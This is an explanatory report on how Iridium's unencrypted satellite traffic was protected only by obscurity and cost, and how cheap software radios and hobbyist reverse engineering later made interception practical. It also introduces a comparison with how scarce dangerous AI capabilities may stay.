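# Security by Obscurity in the Iridium Satellite System and the Scarcity of Dangerous AI Capabilities

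## What is Iridium, and what is security by obscurity?

Iridium is a satellite network that carries telephone calls and data to and from any point on Earth. Its engineers designed it in the 1990s and left most of its radio traffic unencrypted, so anyone who could receive and decode the signals could read them. They seem to have expected that hardly anyone would manage this, because the equipment was specialised and expensive. Cheap radio hardware later removed that obstacle. Some plans for artificial intelligence (AI) rest on a similar expectation that the most dangerous AI capabilities will remain available to only a few, because the computing power, skill or permission needed to use them is hard to get. The question is whether Iridium's history is a valid precedent for AI.

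### The network

The American electronics company Motorola developed the system. The first plan called for 77 satellites, hence the name (iridium has atomic number 77), but 66 turned out to be enough. Commercial service began on 1 November 1998, according to ICAO (2020), a working paper that the United States submitted to the International Civil Aviation Organization on the company's behalf. The 66 active satellites fly in six near-polar orbits, eleven to an orbit, and each circles the planet in about 100 minutes.

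Iridium's satellites orbit at about 780 km, far lower than most communications satellites, which sit some 35,000 km up, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation and appear stationary. According to *Network*, a page on Iridium's website, the lower orbit provides stronger signals and allows smaller antennas that need less power. This is why a handheld phone can reach a satellite. Each satellite also has radio links to four others, so a call can pass from satellite to satellite until it reaches a gateway, a ground station that connects to the ordinary telephone network or the internet.

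Customers use the network through handsets, pagers and data modems. Many of the modems sit unattended on shipping containers or ocean buoys and send short bursts of data about position or conditions. Ships and aircraft carry larger terminals. Iridium (2026) reported 2,627,000 billable subscribers at the end of June 2026, 6% more than a year before, and named the US government as its largest single customer, with 17% of service revenue. The company has agreed to a takeover by the launch firm Rocket Lab, which the two expect to complete in mid-2027. The network has a growing customer base, some of it military, so its security still matters.

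An eavesdropper would listen to the L-band link, the radio link near 1.6 GHz between the satellites and users' devices. Each satellite points 48 beams at the ground, and each beam covers a patch, or cell, about 600 km across. Microwave Journal's *The Iridium LEO Satellite System for Global Mobile Communications* puts the total at 3,168 cells, of which 2,150 are enough to cover the Earth. When a satellite transmits to one phone, its signal reaches the whole cell, an area of about 280,000 square kilometres, a little less than Italy.

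Transmissions from a device up to the satellite are much harder to overhear. Jedermann, Kulpinski and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Security Analysis of the Iridium Satellite Radio Link*, found that they could receive these signals only within about 20 to 30 km of the device. A distant listener therefore receives only what the satellite sends down, which is the other party's voice in a phone call and whatever the far end sends back in a data session.

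Jedermann and colleagues recorded Iridium's downlink for more than a month in early 2025 and measured its entropy, or how random the data appear. Well-encrypted data look random, unlike plain text. Of roughly 1.5 million frames that carried users' calls, messages or data, 88.5% had low entropy, which suggests that they were not encrypted. This figure is heavily influenced by one category, largely short data messages, which made up nearly three quarters of the sample and contained almost no random-looking frames. About two thirds of internet data frames and 46% of voice frames did look random. Compressed data also look random, so these shares are best read as a rough upper limit on how much was encrypted. The network encrypts none of the common frame types by default, so users who want secrecy have to add their own encryption. A few evidently do, because the team found some voice calls that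 had probably gone through an add-on scrambler.

### Secret designs and secret keys

Security by obscurity means relying on an attacker's ignorance of a system, or on the difficulty of studying it, instead of on a secret key or some other tested protection. If you hide your house key under a flowerpot, for example, even an excellent lock protects the house only until somebody lifts the pot. Jedermann and colleagues apply the phrase to Iridium, though they offer it as a guess about the designers' thinking.

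The classic objection to security by obscurity comes from *La cryptographie militaire*, an article by the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs that a French military journal published in January 1883. Armies needed a cipher that many officers could use for years over telegraph lines that the enemy might tap. Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for such a cipher. Three are practical: it must suit the telegraph, one person must be able to carry and operate it, and it must be easy to use under strain. The other three concern security. The system must be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like. The system itself must not need to be secret, so that it can fall into the enemy's hands without harm.

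Engineers now call that last requirement Kerckhoffs's principle: a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers who follow the principle don't have to publish a design, but they work as though the enemy already had a copy.

Kerckhoffs was referring to the secrecy of the cipher's physical apparatus, not of its key. The apparatus is the tables, codebooks and mechanical devices that people need to use the cipher. He argued that even if no officer is suspected of treason, when too many people hold the secret, the army risks losing it in every engagement that any of them fights in. The only way to protect such a system is to give it to very few people, which in 1883 meant the commanders-in-chief, and then it is of little use to the rest of the army. He allowed that plenty of ingenious tricks will do for a brief exchange of letters between a few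 people.

Obscurity is a poor way to protect Iridium, because the system is meant for indefinite use by millions of people and every handset contains a working copy of the design. Anyone can buy a handset and take it apart. Jedermann and colleagues did much of this reverse engineering themselves, and also used developer guides and leaked technical documents.

Keys and designs are both secrets, but it is better to rely on a secret key, partly because keys are easier to replace. If an officer loses a key, the correspondents agree on a new one, and the damage is limited to the messages already sent. (Kerckhoffs warned that even this was harder than it sounded in the middle of a long campaign.) If the enemy learns the design, somebody has to invent another one, build it and get it to every user. Iridium shows how slow that can be. The company had an opportunity to close an old gap when it replaced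 all its satellites between 2017 and 2019, but according to ICAO the new ones are completely backwards compatible, so older devices still use the older radio link.

Keys and designs also differ in how much work it takes to discover them. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all, and each extra digit doubles that work while adding almost none for the defender. Whoever succeeded would have only one user's key and would have to start again for the next. A design only has to be discovered once, because the first person to work it out can publish it for everyone else.

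Iridium's SIM cards, which identify subscribers to the network much as those in mobile phones do, contain both kinds of secret. Each card holds its own 128-bit key and uses a formula called COMP128-1, also used in early mobile phones, to turn that key into a proof of identity. The telephone industry kept the formula secret until 1998, when three researchers published it and showed that it was weak, which left every card that used it vulnerable. Mobile operators moved to better formulas in the early 2000s, but Iridium did not. Jedermann and colleagues needed six minutes and 20,711 queries to extract the key from a card they had bought. An attacker would need the victim's card in hand to do the same, and the stolen key would allow impersonation, which is a separate matter from listening in. The key gave far less protection than its length implies because the formula had a flaw, which secrecy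 had kept outside experts from finding for years.

Obscurity still has some value. Armed forces routinely keep their cipher designs secret, which is sensible provided the ciphers would be secure without the secrecy. An attacker who must first work out how a system operates spends time and money and may give himself away. The delay itself can also be useful. Kerckhoffs reported that some of his contemporaries thought a cipher only needed to resist for three or four hours, because a battlefield order is out of date by then. He disagreed for two reasons. Some messages matter for much longer than a day, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. And an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. These objections don't apply where a secret expires quickly and one success does not lead to others, so in those cases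 difficulty alone may be enough.

A simple way to separate good uses of obscurity from bad ones is to ask how much protection would remain if an attacker knew how everything worked and had the right tools. A well-made cipher with a secret key would keep nearly all of its protection, while an ordinary Iridium message would have none unless the sender had encrypted it first.

### Three kinds of scarcity

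Jedermann and colleagues describe Iridium's supposed reliance on obscurity as "relying on physical difficulty and limited public knowledge". These two barriers can be overcome at different times. Someone who wants to listen to Iridium needs an antenna, a receiver that can follow brief bursts of signal across many narrow channels, and a computer to process them. They also need to know how the bursts are laid out and what the bits in them stand for. Iridium never published this information, and without it the received signal is unintelligible.

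A third requirement is access, or being able to reach the system. Access to Iridium's signal was never scarce, because it comes down over hundreds of kilometres and a listener needs only a clear view of the sky. In many other systems, access is the main barrier. Guards protect a bank vault, for example, even though the vault is not obscure and a professional would not find it especially hard to understand.

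An attacker needs equipment, knowledge and access, so lacking any one of them can prevent an attack even when the other two are easy to get. Knowledge differs from the other two because one person can end its scarcity for everyone. If an expert writes a program that does the hard part and gives it away, later users only need to know how to run it.

The AI counterparts of these three are compute, expertise and access. Compute means computation and the hardware that performs it. Training compute is the total computation used to produce a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Some developers instead keep the weights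 on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so they can refuse a request or close an account. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and it loses that status when enough better ones appear.

In the rest of this report, a capability is "scarce" when few actors have it because compute, expertise or access is hard to get. Building a strong model takes expertise, and using its output to cause harm may too. Access can mean having the model's weights or just an account with the company that holds them.

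A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that would let a person or small group do large-scale harm that would be impossible or much harder without it. This excludes much bad behaviour by AI systems, such as insults, factual errors and ordinary fraud. This report returns to two examples, cyberattacks and biology. A cyberattack involves finding unknown flaws in widely used software and writing code that exploits them, for instance to shut down hospitals or power grids. Defenders want the ability to find flaws as much as attackers do, because they have to find flaws in order to repair them. In biology, the fear is that a model could guide someone through obtaining, growing or altering a dangerous pathogen. A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, but making a pathogen also takes laboratory work, with materials and practised manual skill that a model's weights do not contain.

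## What did Iridium rely on to keep its traffic private?

We can only infer why Iridium's designers left calls unencrypted. Jedermann and colleagues, writing in 2026, say only that the assumption "might have been" that most attackers could not get the specialised equipment, which in the 1990s meant a large dish and analogue receivers. They also suggest that encryption would have complicated the system, that governments restricted its export, and that satellite links were slow. By 2007 Iridium was telling customers in writing that interception was too difficult for almost anyone. These statements came more than eight years after service began, and the original operating company had gone bankrupt in the meantime. They are good evidence of what the later owners believed, or wanted customers to believe, but much weaker evidence of what Motorola's engineers were thinking in 1990.

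### The design documents of 1990

Motorola announced the system in June 1990. Its *Iridium Backgrounder* and the accompanying press releases cover orbits, cells, voice coding and likely customers, but mention neither privacy nor encryption. Six months later, the company applied to the US communications regulator for a licence. Its *Iridium System Application* (1990) describes plans to encrypt and authenticate the commands that control the satellites, so that no outsider could take one over. Motorola's engineers clearly knew how to use encryption and thought it worthwhile for their own spacecraft.

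One company would send the satellite commands from a few ground stations it controlled, whereas encrypting calls would have meant putting a cipher into millions of phones and selling them in nearly every country. The lack of call encryption therefore doesn't show that Iridium's designers thought calls were safe without it.

Motorola's plans in the application also fit badly with relying on secrecy. The company expected to make an "open system" functional specification available so that other manufacturers could design and build Iridium phones, which would have made the interface hard to keep secret for long. It also expected a basic handset to cost about $2,000 and a pager $200 to $300, and forecast six million subscribers by 2001, each with a radio that could receive and decode the satellites' signals. By 2007 Iridium was describing the interface as proprietary, so secrecy may have become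 part of the protection only after the main design choices were made.

Most of the six million customers were to be civilians, such as business travellers, lorry drivers and boat owners. Motorola expected the US armed forces to take 10,000 subscriptions, for non-combat use. Unencrypted calls would not have seemed strange to customers like these, because American mobile phones of the time didn't encrypt calls either, and anyone with a suitable scanner could listen in. Motorola was the largest US maker of those phones, and its engineers may simply have carried on as usual, without any theory about who might be listening.

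Export law looks like the strongest of the reasons that Jedermann and colleagues suggest. The US government classed most encryption equipment as munitions until the end of 1996, and Motorola had to settle parts of the satellite design by late 1991. Motorola hoped to sell 400,000 units to foreign governments alone. But export law did not rule out encryption. The designers of GSM, the European digital mobile phone standard from which Iridium borrowed heavily, faced similar restrictions and created a deliberately weaker cipher for some countries.

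Simplicity is another plausible reason Iridium left out GSM's voice encryption, although much of the work was already done. Iridium copied GSM's method of checking a subscriber's identity, during which the SIM card also calculates a fresh session key. A GSM phone then uses that key to encrypt the call. Iridium's cards calculate the key too, but the network had no cipher to use it in and no equipment to decrypt the call at the other end.

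The slow links do very little to explain the lack of encryption. A cipher like GSM's combines each bit of speech with one bit derived from the key, so it doesn't lengthen the message. The burden of encryption would have been trivial compared with that of the error protection Motorola was already planning, which would expand the voice signal from 4,800 to about 8,500 bits per second.

Export rules and ordinary industry practice therefore explain the missing encryption at least as well as a belief that interception was too hard. The designers may also have believed this, but these documents don't show it.

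### What Iridium told aviation users in 2007

The belief does appear in ICAO (2007), a draft manual dated 21 March 2007 on using Iridium for aircraft communications. Iridium itself supplied the information in the relevant chapter, which compares the network with the aviation body's standards. The security section lists five complications for anyone trying to build a monitoring device for the L-band link:

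- The radio interface is proprietary.
- Doppler shifts are large and continually changing.
- Calls move frequently between beams and between satellites.
- Devices transmit in bursts and share channels by taking turns.
- The modulation, interleaving and coding are complicated.

A short note further down adds that nothing prevents users from applying their own encryption.

Iridium made the same argument more boldly in a confidential slide deck that WikiLeaks released in 2008. Jedermann and colleagues identify it as a 2007 presentation by David Wigglesworth for a forum of data-link users. According to Vice, which reported on the slides in August 2015, they described a monitoring device as "probably beyond the reach of all but the most determined adversaries". The rest of the sentence is so close to the manual's wording that both probably come from the same company text, so they are better treated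 as one piece of evidence. Iridium was also trying to win over aviation customers and had good reason to sound reassuring. Even so, by 2007 at least, it was relying on security by obscurity, because it offered the difficulty of interception as protection for traffic that it did not encrypt.

ICAO's aviation standards did not require Iridium to prevent outsiders from listening. Their three security requirements are to protect messages from tampering, to withstand attacks that would degrade the service, and to keep out unauthorised intruders.

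Iridium also argued in the manual that an intruder would find it hard to command the satellites. It called the necessary equipment and software "rare" and extremely hard to obtain. An intruder would also need to know the right file directories and command formats, and would need long practice in using them. But this obscurity was in addition to other protections. The control centre had guards, badge-locked doors, passwords and firewalls, and Motorola's original plan had included encrypted commands. An ordinary customer's call had no such backup if interception proved easier than Iridium thought.

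### How much protection each complication gave

The five complications protect traffic in different ways. Secrecy works until somebody publishes the secret, and the cost of equipment deters attackers until the equipment gets cheaper or a richer attacker comes along. Some of the complications are little more than inconveniences that slow down a competent listener without stopping one.

**Doppler shift** mainly makes Iridium's signals harder to receive. A satellite's signal arrives at a slightly higher frequency as the satellite approaches and a slightly lower one as it recedes, like the pitch of a passing siren. ICAO gives a maximum shift of 37.5 kHz in either direction. Iridium's ordinary channels are only about 41 kHz wide, so a receiver fixed on the nominal frequency could be off by almost a full channel. The shift isn't secret, since anyone who knows a satellite's orbit can calculate it,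 and Iridium's own devices correct for it all the time. In April 2004, a modem built around one of these devices stayed connected aboard a NASA research rocket travelling at up to 5,400 km/h.

**Handoffs** inconvenience an eavesdropper who wants the whole conversation. The satellites move at about 27,000 km/h, so during a long call the phone has to switch from beam to beam and eventually to another satellite, and the eavesdropper has to follow. But the network also sends the phone's instructions for each switch unencrypted, so the eavesdropper can read them. The route is also fairly predictable. Motorola noted in the *Iridium Backgrounder* that a call would usually pass to one of two neighbouring cells, whereas an ordinary mobile call might pass to any of six. Many eavesdroppers wouldn't need to follow at all, because a short data message often takes only a second or so to send.

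**Burst transmission** makes eavesdropping harder, and in the 1990s it probably made it much harder. Iridium divides time into frames of 90 milliseconds, each with four slots for signals going up and four for signals coming down. A phone on a call therefore receives a short burst about eleven times a second, with other people's bursts in between. An eavesdropper has to catch them all and sort them into conversations. Jedermann and colleagues did this by grouping bursts that kept recurring on nearly the same frequency at the right intervals. This takes computing power, but the principle was well known because GSM phones share their channels in much the same way.

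**Modulation, interleaving and coding** help a message get through rather than hide it, although they sound the most like encryption. None of them uses a secret key. Modulation represents bits as changes in a radio wave. Coding adds extra bits so that the receiver can repair errors, and interleaving rearranges the bits so that a moment of interference does not wipe out a whole run of them. Parts of the scheme were never secret. Motorola named the type of modulation in its public application, and the draft manual that lists complicated modulation as an obstacle also has sections on signal format, frame structure and frequencies.

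The last of the five, **the proprietary interface**, was the only real secret. A listener who had solved all the radio problems still needed to know what the bits stood for. To recover speech, the listener also had to decode the output of a Digital Voice Systems voice coder adapted to Iridium's channel. Working this out was hard for the first person who tried, but much easier for everyone else once hobbyists had published decoding software in the 2010s.

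An ordinary handset handles all five complications, but only for its own call. An eavesdropper's main expense was handling them for strangers' calls, on channels not known in advance and preferably for many calls at once.

Most of these obstacles were side effects of design choices made for other reasons. The Doppler shifts and handoffs came from the low orbit, and Motorola said it chose the burst format and modulation to use spectrum efficiently and keep phones simple. Because privacy was a by-product, Iridium had no simple way to increase it as eavesdroppers got better, whereas the owner of a cipher can switch to a longer key.

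Distance was a stronger defence, but it protected only what a device itself transmitted, and it protected aircraft less than phones on the ground. ICAO estimated that an eavesdropper could pick up an in-flight aircraft's transmissions from 250 to 350 km away. An eavesdropper could also target the link between the satellites and a gateway, but this required a tracking antenna near the gateway that had to find a new satellite every ten minutes. The gateways were in Arizona and Hawaii, which made this awkward for a foreign intelligence service. An eavesdropper who only wanted the satellite's signals to a phone could avoid both problems.

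### The customers who added encryption

The US Defense Department did not rely on any of this to protect its secrets. On 6 December 2000 it awarded the new owners a two-year, $72 million contract with unlimited airtime for 20,000 government users. DVIDS's *DoD Gets Global With Satellite-Phone System* (2000) describes a "special encryption sleeve" for the improved handset. It lists special forces operations and combat search and rescue among the system's uses, which went beyond the non-combat calls Motorola had forecast.

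The following June the National Security Agency (NSA) certified the attachment for voice calls up to Top Secret (Space Daily, *NSA certifies Iridium Security Module*, 2001). The NSA both intercepts foreign communications and approves ciphers for the US government, and few organisations knew more about intercepting radio traffic. Evidently it did not consider a complicated signal enough to protect classified conversations.

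Encryption took a while to reach users. Gregson reported that same month, in *Iridium ships 1000 secure phones, announces availability of data services*, that the first 1,000 phones with sleeves were being shipped. About 4,000 handsets were already in operation, some of them with forces in Bosnia and Kosovo, so many military calls had probably gone unencrypted. The sleeve was also a little awkward to use, because callers had to connect normally, check that both had secure phones, and then press a button. This protected what they said but not the fact that they were talking, since the network had already set up the call over its ordinary channels. Both ends needed suitable equipment, although a special interface at the Defense Department's gateway allowed calls to the government's existing secure desk phones.

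Other governments could buy similar protection. According to SatNews' *Sectra's Secure Satellite Speakeasie* (2008), the Swedish firm Sectra extended its Tiger secure phones, which it sold to officials and armed forces, to work over Iridium. The customers with the most to lose from eavesdropping were paying for encryption, sometimes years before Iridium told aviation users how hard interception would be.

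### Who could listen

Governments could also buy equipment to intercept Iridium calls. SpaceNews described one such system, the EL/K-7099, made by Elta, a subsidiary of the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries. The article is undated, but it mentions concerns about interference from spreading WiMax networks, which suggests the late 2000s, roughly when Iridium was making its claims about determined adversaries. The laptop-controlled system weighed 30 kg, and one person could carry it or fit it in a vehicle. Elta claimed in its marketing that the system could intercept at least four calls at once, on Iridium and several rival networks. A London firm, K9 Electronics, was advertising an Iridium interception system as a future product.

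Sales literature doesn't prove that the equipment works, and Bob Roe, who ran the government business of the satellite reseller Stratos, told SpaceNews that existing interception technology had had very limited success. But he also called it "a thorn in our side for a few years now" and said that most of the firm's customers used some form of encryption. These were largely government customers, which may explain the difference from the traffic that Jedermann and colleagues recorded in 2025, which was mostly unencrypted.

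Companies have continued to sell monitoring equipment since then. Defense Advancement's *SIGINT System for Tri-Band Satellite Phone Monitoring* (2021) describes an 8 kg system from Horizon that monitors Iridium and two other networks from aircraft or drones. An airborne receiver helps with the distance problem because a phone's own transmissions are much easier to pick up from high above than from behind a hill. The German manufacturer Rohde & Schwarz also includes Iridium in the monitoring range it describes in *Satellite intelligence*.

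The barrier probably never kept out the major intelligence services. They had the antennas and the engineers, and they could buy handsets to take apart. There is no direct evidence that any of them listened to Iridium in its early years, but Jedermann and colleagues think it highly plausible that well-resourced attackers already knew about the weaknesses, and even Iridium made an exception for the most determined in its slide. Smaller governments without that expertise had a harder time until they could buy a finished system, which seems to have become possible by the late 2000s.

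Obscurity kept Iridium's traffic private for longer from criminals, business rivals, private investigators and curious amateurs, who lacked a government's money or standing. Technical difficulty was one reason. Another was that Elta needed the Israeli defence ministry's approval to sell its system, so even a private buyer with enough money might have been turned away.

How well the barrier protected users therefore depended on who wanted to listen. It gave a yacht owner worried about nosy strangers years of fairly good privacy, but it gave much less to an aid worker or journalist in a war zone, whose most likely eavesdropper was a government. Neither the users nor Iridium could have known when the protection stopped working, because receiving a radio signal leaves no trace on the network.

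## How did intercepting Iridium become cheap?

Between 1998 and 2015, radios, disks and processors became far cheaper because of demand unrelated to satellites. Iridium's signals were no simpler, since the satellites still moved just as fast, transmissions still came in bursts, and the company still kept the format secret. Two German hobbyists known as Sec and schneider, from the Munich branch of the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club (CCC), then spent nearly two years working out what the bits meant. They published most of their code, so others could build on it.

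### Recording first and tuning later

A conventional radio receives one channel at a time because its filter blocks all other frequencies, so the listener has to choose the channel before a signal arrives. This works for a broadcast station, whose frequency is fixed, but an Iridium signal's Doppler shift changes constantly and can move it almost a full channel away from its nominal frequency. Each satellite is also in view for only about eight minutes, according to the slides of an early CCC talk, *Iridium Talk Komplett*. The band has room for about 250 channels, and a call can start on any of those used for traffic. The network directs a phone to the right channel, but an eavesdropper with one tuned receiver has to guess, and buying 250 receivers is expensive.

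A software-defined radio (SDR) digitises a wide band of spectrum and leaves tuning and decoding to software. The hardware shifts the whole band down to a lower frequency, measures the signal millions of times a second and sends the measurements to a computer, which filters and tunes by doing arithmetic on them. Vice reported that Sec described the approach as asking for "all the frequencies at once" and searching for Iridium afterwards.

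This makes the Doppler shift much easier to handle. Software can divide the recording into short stretches, calculate the energy at each frequency, and mark where a burst stands out from the background noise. If the satellite's motion has shifted a burst up by 30 kHz, the burst is still in the recording, so the software can measure the offset, subtract it and read the bits. It doesn't need to know beforehand which channel a call will use, and it can process any number of simultaneous calls one by one because they are all in the same recording.

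The slides describe another advantage as "Capture once, decode often". If a program misses some bursts, its author can improve it and run it again on the same data. Iridium's users could therefore lose their privacy retroactively. A listener who recorded a phone call in 2014, when nobody had published a way to decode the speech, could have kept the file and played the call a year or two later.

Recording everything takes a lot of storage. The Iridium band is 10.5 MHz wide. An SDR takes two measurements at each instant, which together record how strong the wave is and where it is in its cycle. With both, it only has to sample slightly more often than the band is wide, or about 11 million times a second. If each measurement takes one byte, a sample takes two:

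- 11 million samples per second × 2 bytes = 22 MB per second
- 22 MB per second × 3,600 seconds ≈ 80 GB per hour

Sec and schneider gave the second figure in a talk in December 2015. A decent home computer in 1998 had a hard disk of perhaps 8 GB. Recording the entire band would have filled it in six minutes, less time than one satellite takes to cross the sky, and most disks of the time could not have written data that fast. By 2015 a one-terabyte disk was cheap and common, and could hold about twelve hours of recording.

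A computer that can decode the signals as fast as they arrive doesn't need the big disk, because most of the recording is noise. Sec and schneider detected about 2,000 bursts a second and turned about 1,200 of them into frames. A data frame carries at most 312 bits of content, so an hour of decoded traffic comes to less than 170 MB. The 1998 disk could have held nearly two days of that. But a top home processor of late 1998 ran at 450 million cycles a second, or about 40 cycles per sample, which is very little for finding, correcting and decoding every burst. Even in 2015, the pair's software could keep up with only about 2 MHz of the band. For anything wider, they recorded to disk and decoded the signals later.

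A cheap SDR would therefore have been of limited use to an enthusiast in 1998, who couldn't have stored its output or processed it in time. The radios also became cheap, and the cheapest were USB sticks made for watching digital television. One of these covered only 20% to 40% of the Iridium band, but that was enough for pager messages. Iridium didn't control the price of television sticks or hard disks, and the difficulties it had listed for aviation users in 2007 included nothing about either.

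The antenna was probably never as much of an obstacle as people thought. Jedermann and colleagues assume it had to be a large dish, but the 2014 slides list the need for a large or tracking antenna among the "myths" that put people off. The slides are more convincing, because every Iridium handset receives the satellite's signal through a small antenna that doesn't track anything. A dish gives a cleaner signal and picks up more distant beams, but it isn't needed to receive the beam overhead. Some of Iridium's protection may have come from a mistaken belief that satellites were too hard for amateurs, which Schneider described to the August 2015 audience as "kind of a myth".

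### From pager messages to phone calls

Before cheap SDRs were common, a student named McDonough intercepted Iridium's traffic during a summer project in 2010 at the Southwest Research Institute, a laboratory in Texas. *Iridium Satellite Signal Exploitation* describes how McDonough tracked a satellite with a high-gain antenna, anticipated its transmissions and uncovered their content. Only three years earlier, Iridium had been telling customers how hard this was, but McDonough managed some version of it in one summer with the laboratory's support.

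Sec had read Iridium's claim and took it as a challenge. He told the 2015 audience that he "kind of liked this" and that it made him think he could perhaps do it.

The pair began with pagers. CCC's *Iridium Pager Hacking* (2014), the abstract of their talk that December, explains that they chose pagers because the devices only receive and, given their age, were probably not using cryptography. Documentation was scarce, but SDR made it possible to look at the signals directly. The pager channels also occupy only about 500 kHz, which a cheap radio and an ordinary computer can handle. By the time of the talk, the pair could read the messages.

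In August 2015 the organisers of the Chaos Communication Camp, an outdoor hacker gathering near Berlin, handed out 4,500 electronic badges that were working software-defined radios (SDRs). Using only the antenna printed on its circuit board, a badge could pick up 22% of the Iridium packets that a proper antenna would catch, and up to half of the pager traffic. A laptop did the decoding, although a Raspberry Pi 2, a computer that cost about $35, was just powerful enough. Iridium correctly told Vice that pagers made up a tiny fraction of its traffic. Pager messages were about 0.5% of the user-data packets that Jedermann and colleagues collected ten years later, but that small share was reassuring only as long as nobody could read the other traffic.

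Four months later, in December 2015, Sec and schneider showed that they could also decode text messages, short data bursts, some internet sessions and phone calls. On stage, they played a call they had recorded from their own group's phone. They had also taken the phone about 300 km from Munich, placed a call, and received about half of it at home. The short data messages included positions from tuna-fishing buoys and directions sent to the rescue helicopters of ADAC, a German motoring club.

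Most of this work was reverse engineering, and the radio was a small part. Reverse engineering is slow and depends on having something to compare against. Sec said Iridium rearranges some of its control bits in the most bizarre order he had seen. One of those bits is missing, apparently because the designers ran out of room and relied on error correction to restore it.

They had a lot of help. Dieter, a member of the open-source mobile phone project Osmocom, obtained an Iridium test set, an instrument for checking the phones, and let them experiment with it. He also analysed its firmware (the software built into the device) and worked out the format of several message types. Another colleague, tnt, extracted the firmware of a short-burst modem from an update file. The modems cost the group about €50 each. With the right setting, one of them printed a continuous log of what it was receiving,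 under a notice dated 1990. The log confirmed guesses that the pair had made from the radio signal alone.

Speech was harder because Iridium's voice coder is undocumented. But tnt had already decoded a related coder used by Thuraya, a rival satellite phone network, and quickly produced a version for Iridium. Sec found the original coder in the modem's firmware, which Iridium offered as a free download even though it kept its specifications private. The coder took more than a minute to process each second of speech in a simulator, so he automatically translated it into a common programming language. The translated version ran quickly, and its output exactly matched a real phone's.

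The first of these talks came sixteen years after Iridium's launch, but the work behind them took only about two years. If technical difficulty had been the only barrier, the work would probably have taken longer. The summer project of 2010 also suggests that there were other barriers. For much of those sixteen years, probably very few people outside governments had both the equipment and a reason to try.

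The pair could not read some of the traffic. They regularly saw groups of bursts on three channels at once that looked like voice, but they could not decode them and suspected encryption. They also could not identify the contents of about 70% of one large class of data packets, many of which were just zeros.

Everyone who came later could start from the published code. Jedermann and colleagues used it in their own system to detect bursts and recognise message types, and added methods for joining the pieces into complete conversations. Hobbyists used the code for other purposes. *CCC Conference Talk*, a 2024 post on a website for SDR enthusiasts, mentions a community that had taken advantage of the overlap between Iridium and ACARS, a system for sending short text messages to and from aircraft.

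The pair returned with an update in December 2024, at which they showed a text message between two employees of the German Foreign Office. CCC's *Investigating the Iridium Satellite Network* (2024) says that hardware and software had "improved massively" since 2015, and that a Raspberry Pi could now extract data from an SDR. Fabbri's *White Hat Hackers Expose Security Flaws In Iridium Satellite Communications*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, quotes the satellite analyst Christian von der Ropp as saying that free software and $400 of equipment are enough to start intercepting.

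They could also locate devices registered with the US Defense Department to within about 4 km. When a device registers, the network's reply includes the device's estimated position, unencrypted, so the add-on encryption that protects a conversation doesn't hide where the caller is.

According to *38c3*, an attendee's account, surprisingly many of the decoded calls and texts were test messages. Cheap interception lets a listener collect everything over a large area, but someone still has to find the interesting parts.

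### What the 2026 analysis measured

The hobbyists' talks proved that people could read Iridium traffic but gave only a rough idea of how much of it was open. To measure this, Jedermann and colleagues captured 186.8 million frames between January and March 2025. Many were housekeeping frames, such as synchronisation signals (17%) and network status broadcasts (14%), and another 20% could not be classified. They reassembled the frames carrying users' data into about 1.58 million packets. In a test on 100 internet sessions spread over several frames, they recovered the complete content of 78.

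To protect users' privacy, the team discarded the content and kept only statistics, including each packet's entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a message uses the 256 possible values of a byte. If p is the share of bytes with a particular value, the entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the values. It is zero when a message repeats one value and reaches its maximum, 8 bits per byte, when a message uses all 256 equally often. The team found one cluster of packets at about 4 to 5, which is typical of text, and another above 7. Entropy was low, meaning no higher than 7, in 88.5% of packets.

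Many of the packets above 7 were probably just compressed. Sec and schneider noticed that Windows computers compressed their internet sessions over the network by default, and every phone call goes through a voice coder that removes redundancy.

Short messages can produce the opposite error, in which encrypted data is counted as readable. A message of 100 bytes can contain at most 100 different values, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6, however well the sender encrypted it. Only messages of at least 128 bytes can reach 7, and random data usually needs to be somewhat longer. The modems that the Munich group bought could receive messages of at most 270 bytes, and a position report is often much shorter. If the team measured each message separately, as its description suggests, it would have made this error with some encrypted messages.

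This matters because the category that dominates the sample consists of short data bursts and messages that manage the connection. Only 769 of its 1,144,874 packets had high entropy. Leaving out that category changes the result a great deal:

| Packets counted | Total | High entropy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All user-data packets | 1,575,434 | 181,379 | 11.5% |
| Without short bursts and connection messages | 430,560 | 180,610 | 41.9% |
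| Voice, internet data and pagers only | 110,935 | 62,940 | 56.7% |

The last row also leaves out signals specific to the new satellites. None of these percentages measures the share of traffic that was encrypted, which could be well below the last two figures. However, the 88.5% does not prove that nearly nine in ten Iridium conversations are open to anyone. The fact that people can read the messages is better evidence that Iridium traffic is not encrypted by default. For example, the team found usernames and passwords in plain text, and in a single week recorded more than 130,000 messages containing coordinates. They could not match a position to a particular device without also looking at the content.

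The team tested active attacks as well, on its own equipment and with transmissions confined to shielded rooms:

- **Authentication:** a copy of one of the team's own SIM cards registered on the real network and could send and receive mail as if it were the original.
- **Spoofing:** a test device accepted false messages from an imitation satellite, because Iridium requires devices to prove their identity but never proves its own.
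- **Jamming:** a weak interfering signal was enough to stop a nearby device from connecting, and the newer devices are as vulnerable as the old ones.

These attacks are more demanding than eavesdropping. Spoofing and jamming, for example, require a transmitter near the victim, which others can detect and trace. Still, convincingly imitating an Iridium satellite would have been a serious engineering project in the 1990s, but the team did it with the kind of equipment a hobbyist can buy.

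### Why the flaw lasted

Sec and schneider gave their first talks before Iridium launched its replacement satellites, but the company had already promised that old devices would work with the new ones. If the new satellites had encrypted everything, phones, aircraft terminals and ocean buoys already in use would have stopped working, because they weren't built to decrypt the signal. Many of these devices are hard to reach, and some are the only link to the outside world for the people or instruments that depend on them. Jedermann and colleagues estimate that hundreds of thousands of older devices are probably still in use.

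Iridium had promised that its new satellites would work with customers' existing equipment, so the hobbyists' software would remain useful too. In December 2015 Sec and schneider gave this compatibility as a reason to study Iridium, because the effort would not be wasted.

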